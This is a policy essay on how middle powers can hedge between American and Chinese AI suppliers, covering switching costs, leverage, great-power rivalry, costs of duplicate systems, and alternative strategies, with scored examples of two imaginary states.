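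Chips are different. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was "probably many years behind", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent has an interest in saying so, but Huawei's small output also suggests that China is behind.

A government can check this condition by testing both suppliers' systems on a sample of its own work and counting how often each meets the required standard. It should repeat the test every year, because its needs will change too. If a tax office starts to expect more of AI, a Chinese model that passed on 90% of cases last year might pass on only 70% this year without having become worse.

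The condition would fail if the leader moved far ahead in work that matters to the customer, or if the second supplier stopped selling abroad. The latter could happen if Beijing adopts the limits it is reportedly considering.

### Low switching costs

An alternative AI model protects a state only if the state can switch to it before the damage becomes unbearable. Suppose a government runs 40 AI services and has four teams that can move them. If each move takes a team three weeks, the last service returns after 30 weeks. If the software already accepts either model and each move takes two days, the last service returns after four working weeks.

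Chatham House warns that lock-in can build up unnoticed as agencies adopt one company's data formats and programming interfaces and their staff learn only its tools. It recommends that governments require suppliers' systems to work together, set aside money for changing suppliers in an emergency, and negotiate with alternative suppliers in advance. A government could also run an essential service on its backup for a week each year. This would reveal problems that wouldn't be apparent from the contract, such as a backup model that misreads the local language.

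States that want to keep hedging may find trained staff the hardest resource to obtain. Malaysia needs 50,000 engineers but produces only 5,000 engineering graduates a year, according to *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026).

Switching costs can also be high in one industry even when the country as a whole looks balanced. Fulcrum's *Neutrality by Sector* shows this for Malaysia, which trades heavily with both powers. Its chip industry depends on American design software and equipment that would be very expensive to abandon. Its rare-earth industry could come to depend on China in the same way, because most of the country's reserves are in a type of clay that companies mine with a technique developed in China. One dependency would not offset the other, since Chinese mining expertise can't keep a chip factory running without American tools.

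### Something the powers need

A state is safer if cutting it off would hurt the power that did so. Forethought gives a hopeful argument that many states could be in this position. AI creates economic value only in combination with other inputs, such as factories, manual labour, expertise and trusted brands. The owners of these inputs might keep most of the gains, because inventors of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small share of the value, and competition may force down AI companies' prices. Most of the inputs are outside the United States, so if other countries can get access to AI, much of the wealth it creates should go to them.

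This argument is stronger for wealth than for leverage. The inputs belong to millions of firms in nearly 200 countries. A government can bargain with an input only if it can withhold the input, the AI power can't easily buy it elsewhere, and withholding it wouldn't ruin the government's own economy. Dutch lithography machines meet at least the first two requirements, but a typical clothing factory meets none. AI-controlled robots could also make some of these inputs easier to replace.

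Forethought therefore proposes ways for middle powers, mainly liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, to secure guaranteed access to frontier AI:

- **Host data centres.** A country provides secure sites for AI companies in return for access to their best models.
- **Adopt AI widely.** The more a country spends on AI, the more revenue the companies lose if they cut it off.
- **Buy shares.** Once AI companies are listed on the stock market, governments invest heavily in return for access guarantees.
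- **Support the United States abroad.** Diplomatic and military help gives Washington a reason to keep its partners strong.
- **Keep China as a plan B.** If Washington refuses access, countries turn to Chinese AI and may even sell China their chips and chipmaking equipment.
- **Demand kill switches.** Much later, allies that supply chips could gain the ability to destroy American data centres if Washington withdraws access.

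Hosting data centres is the most practical of these, but it doesn't guarantee the host any control. From early 2027, a campus on the Indonesian island of Batam will run 170,000 Nvidia chips. As Wong and colleagues describe it, Indonesia supplies the land and power, an Australian company operates the site, and a Singapore-based company is helping to develop it. A host that wants protection has to reserve part of the computing power for itself and make sure its own staff can run it.

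Wide adoption could backfire by making a country more vulnerable to a cut-off. If the country spends $1 billion a year on American AI and would lose $5 billion without it, a cut-off would hurt it five times as much as the supplier. Shares and company guarantees don't bind the US government, so Anthropic had to obey the June 2026 suspension order whatever it had promised its customers.

Forethought's plan is also closer to conditionally siding with the United States than to hedging. A country that gives Washington diplomatic and military support may find it hard to keep a credible option of turning to Beijing. A threat to use the kill switches would be as hard to believe as the threat of force in the proposed superintelligence treaty.

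The best measure of this condition is how long a power would need to replace what the state supplies. If that time falls from ten years to three because the power has built its own factories, the state should try to get guarantees while it still has something to offer.

### Two powers that tolerate dual ties

A state can hedge only if neither power makes it choose. Korolev argues that smaller states hedge most easily while the great-power contest is still uncertain. As the powers build up their strength and start to balance against each other, both put more pressure on the states between them. He measures this balancing partly by troop deployments and defence agreements close to a rival. In *How Smaller States Survive a World on Fire*, he adds that great powers increasingly treat smaller states' behaviour as a security matter.

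Kuik, in *Assessing Hedging in Trump 2.0*, agrees that neutrality is becoming harder to maintain but thinks hedging is still possible because of "peacetime space, cross-sector offsets and multi-actor activism". Malaysia illustrates how a state can offset its ties in one area with ties in another. It has a much closer defence partnership with the United States than with China, but its diplomatic and development ties with China are broader (Kuik 2024, *Explaining Hedging*).

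Such offsets can reassure both powers, but they don't stop either from restricting what the state does in a particular industry. In October 2025, Malaysia signed a trade agreement that requires it to mirror American export controls. It also promised not to enter digital agreements that "jeopardise US interests". According to Fulcrum, the government accepted because Malaysia had sold 120 billion ringgit of electrical and electronic goods to the United States in 2024, and Washington was threatening a 100% tariff on semiconductors. In return, the United States promised to take Malaysia's cooperation into account when deciding on such tariffs.

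Malaysia still helped to found WAICO nine months later. Washington had tolerated, or at least not prevented, Malaysia's diplomatic ties with China while limiting its freedom over technology. The best places to look for shrinking American tolerance are therefore trade agreements, chip licences and cloud contracts, where a clause about other suppliers can matter more than membership of a group. American officials have also sent mixed signals about the groups. In January 2026 Helberg said he was not interested in a "purity test", but by August his department had drafted its letter warning against conflicting memberships.

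A government can make tolerance more likely by acting prudently. Korolev recommends that smaller states reduce risks rather than chase the largest gains, keep their own disputes separate from the great-power contest, and confirm any promise of protection before relying on it. In 2008, Georgia's leaders believed that Russia's armed forces were too backward to invade as they did. A government choosing AI suppliers could make a similar mistake if it publicly played Washington against Beijing because it assumed that a Chinese cloud company would have enough computing capacity for its hospitals in an emergency.

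### Two powers that remain rivals

Hedging would also fail if the powers stopped competing for customers. The two-power model by Clayton and colleagues shows why.

In the earlier example of a country with two equally good suppliers, both products together were worth 66.7 and either alone was worth 50. If each power demands the 16.7 that the country would lose without it, the country keeps 33.3. In general, the country keeps the sum of what each product is worth alone, minus what both are worth together (50 + 50 − 66.7). The next table leaves out any demands about whom the country buys from.

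| What the powers do | Value of both products | Powers take | Country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the United States makes demands; China just sells | 66.7 | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| Each makes its own demands | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Each makes its own demands, and US chip controls make Chinese AI slightly worse | 60.7 | 30.8 | 29.8 |
| They threaten together to withdraw both products | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 |

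Rivalry leaves the country much better off than joint threats do. Clayton and colleagues find that rivalry can also help by leading each power to make its own product more attractive to gain influence, which improves the country's fallback against the other. When each presses the country to buy less from its rival, the two demands partly cancel out. If the powers accommodate each other instead, their demands can reinforce each other and leave the country worse off.

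But the country does even better if its second supplier makes no political demands. Rivalry can also hurt it. In the table, American chip controls weaken its Chinese fallback and reduce what the country keeps from 33.3 to 29.8.

The model also assumes that neither power can make its offer depend on whether the country accepts the other's, which rules out the kind of exclusive membership described in Washington's draft letter. Hedgers therefore gain from rivalry only if the powers compete hard enough to court them, but not so hard that they demand exclusivity.

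When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for the third time that year, they did not go far towards accommodation in this sense. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their earlier meetings had produced agreements to communicate better about AI risks and to extend a trade truce until 10 January 2027. None of these agreements combines the two powers' threats against other countries.

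Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. The move looks much more like containment. It could also hurt the countries that host those data centres, which may lose tenants, and countries that rely on Chinese models as a fallback.

García Herrero saw the September summit, which set up a line for reporting AI incidents, as a sign that the two powers would manage AI between themselves and exclude everyone else. Exclusion weakens other governments' influence over the rules but doesn't necessarily make them worse off. A line that prevents an AI accident from becoming a war would benefit countries that had no part in setting it up.

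A deal that reduced other countries' alternatives would worry hedgers more. For example, Washington might relax its chip controls in return for a Chinese promise to stop releasing powerful open-weight models. The powers might have good safety reasons for such a deal, since criminals can download these models too, but countries that depended on the models would lose their best fallback. Governments could watch for matching restrictions or price rises, and for bargains over which power supplies which region. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

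### No power close to a decisive lead

If one power came close to a decisive strategic advantage, several of the other conditions would fail at about the same time. Its rival's products would no longer be good enough for the most important uses, and the leading power would depend less on other countries' machines, minerals or support. Forethought's strategy depends on the United States needing help to beat China, so it weakens as the United States pulls ahead. Forethought therefore urges middle powers to seek commitments early.

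Warning signs would include a fast-growing gap in military and cyber abilities, or a developer keeping its best models for its own research and its government. Neither sign is reliable, because a leader may hide its progress. A hedger that can't count on a warning should invest some of its money in things nobody can withdraw remotely, such as chips on its own soil, downloaded models and trained engineers. These would keep public services running but would not protect a country from a power with overwhelming military strength.

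An agreed slowdown could make this condition last longer. García Herrero reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to "Pace the Frontier", and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Neither Trump nor Xi agreed to slow down. Amodei also wanted tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Those measures would make it harder for Chinese developers to keep up, so the plan might delay a decisive lead but also leave hedgers with a worse second supplier.

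### What hedging costs

The most visible cost of hedging is paying for duplicate systems. Suppose a cut-off would cost a government 250, and a backup that costs 15 a year would reduce the damage to 50. At a 5% yearly chance of a cut-off, the expected cost is 12.5 a year without the backup and 17.5 with it, so a government that looks only at the average shouldn't buy it. At 10%, the expected cost is 25 without the backup and 20 with it, so the same government should.

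Hedging may also make suppliers trust a government less. Chatham House warns that using American, Chinese and European providers may make all three suspicious, especially in defence and critical infrastructure. In the example, if the backup annoyed the main supplier and raised the chance of a cut-off from 10% to 20%, the expected cost with the backup would rise to 25 and the government would gain nothing from having it. A downloaded model on a government server is less likely to provoke this reaction than a large contract with a rival's cloud company.

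The third drawback of hedging is weaker access to frontier AI. A power may offer its newest chips and models first to partners it trusts. The Emirati company G42 would probably not have received its American chips if it had kept its Chinese hardware. Weaker access matters little to a land registry but could matter a great deal to a cyber defence agency or a company that sells AI services.

Small states also pay more per person to hedge, because a team of 30 engineers maintaining a second system costs about as much in a country of five million people as in one of 50 million.

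### Why models are easier to hedge than chips

García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that export controls can divide the world's AI hardware between rival blocs but can't divide its models in the same way. Officials can count chips and stop shipments, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and distillation leaves almost no trace.

Hedging is also easier with models than with chips because models can be copied. A government can download a second model almost for free, without leaving less for anyone else. A second source of chips requires a factory with spare capacity, since each chip sold to one customer is unavailable to others. Chip sales often need a licence too, which gives US officials a chance to ask about the buyer's other suppliers.

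If a country loses its chip supplier, the chips it already owns give it time to find another supplier but do not remove the need for one. Suppose 10% of its chips fail each year and its demand for computing grows by 30% a year. Chips that met all its needs at first would meet 69% of them after one year and 48% after two.

Cloud services are harder to hedge than models but easier than chips. A government can sign contracts with two providers and move its data between them, but if both run on American chips, neither protects it from a long chip embargo. A state could reasonably hedge its models fully, its cloud services partly, and its chips hardly at all.

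### When another strategy is better

Chatham House describes four strategies for middle powers, and hedging is only one of them.

| Strategy | What the state does | Whom it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes hard to replace in one or two parts of the AI supply chain | States with an existing industrial strength | Technology moves on, or a foreign company buys the key firm |
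| Align | Commits to one power in return for access and protection | States with an urgent security threat, few technical skills or close ties to that power | The power changes its priorities |
| Share | Pools money, rules and purchases with other states | States that face common threats and trust each other | Members disagree or don't keep their commitments |
| Hedge | Combines systems from several countries, including its own | States with strong technical skills and no immediate threat to their survival | High costs and suspicious suppliers |

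Specialising is better than hedging when a state's problem is that nobody needs it. Building an industry that both powers rely on might solve that problem, while adding a second supplier would not. Chatham House advises governments to concentrate on one or two niches and to give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers. It regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind for more than $500 million as a major strategic loss for Britain.

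Siding with one power is better when the state faces an urgent danger that only this power can help with, or when it can't manage several systems. Chatham House recommends a written agreement that covers access, data and the conditions under which either side may suspend the arrangement. It would be most valuable if it bound the power's government as well as its companies. The state should also keep enough of its own experts to judge what it is getting and to be able to leave if the terms get worse.

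Sharing is the most useful response if the powers start to collude, because a second great-power supplier would then give little protection. Chatham House suggests that small groups of states with something in common could coordinate more easily than the whole EU. For example, Gulf states could use their energy resources to build computing centres, and Nordic countries could invest together in data centres.

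These strategies can also support one another. A state with a valuable speciality can hedge more safely, because a power has more to lose by punishing it. But a state that has fully committed to one power can't hedge in the same layer of the AI stack.

### A data-centre host and a poor importer

The two states scored here are imaginary and set at the end of 2026. One is rich in capital and energy and hosts large data centres full of American chips. The other has a low income and no large data centre, and rents cloud services for a few public agencies. The scores are rough judgements of whether each condition fails (0), partly holds (1) or holds (2).

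| Condition | Capital-rich host | Lower-income importer |
|---|---|---|
| Good second supplier | 1: Chinese models are usable, but China can't supply enough chips | 2: cheap models and modest computing power meet most needs |
| Low switching costs | 1: it can afford a second system, but its sites are built around American chips | 1: it has few systems to move and few engineers to move them |
| Something the powers need | 2: energy, money and fast construction | 0: little that affects AI supply |
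| Tolerance of dual ties | 0 for chips: American licences can limit Chinese involvement | 2: neither power has much reason to police such a small customer |
| Powers remain rivals | 2 | 2 |
| No decisive lead | 1: no power has one, but the future is uncertain | 1: the same |
| Total | 7 | 8 |

The importer scores slightly higher than the host, even though it has so little power, because a strong score on one condition can't always make up for a failure on another. Energy and money give the host a lot to bargain with, but they don't give it a second source of chips. The importer can use both powers' products mainly because neither power cares much what it does. It would lose that freedom if it discovered an important mineral or let one of the powers build a base.

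If Washington demanded that both states stop using Chinese technology, the host would lose more by refusing, because its data centres would gradually become obsolete without new American chips. It would do best to side with the United States on chips, keep Chinese open-weight models where its licences allow, and use its energy and capital to obtain written guarantees of access. The importer would lose less by refusing if it had a downloaded model and somewhere to run it, although an American threat to cut aid or trade might still force it to comply.

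If the powers colluded, the host could still offer both of them energy and money. The importer would have nothing to withhold, and it might get fewer of the cheap models and training places that competition had brought it.

Wong and colleagues think building capacity matters far more than hedging for countries as poor as Cambodia and Laos. Such a country should probably spend its first money on engineers rather than on a second foreign contract, because people who can test a model and run it on a small local server would be useful whichever power the country bought from later.
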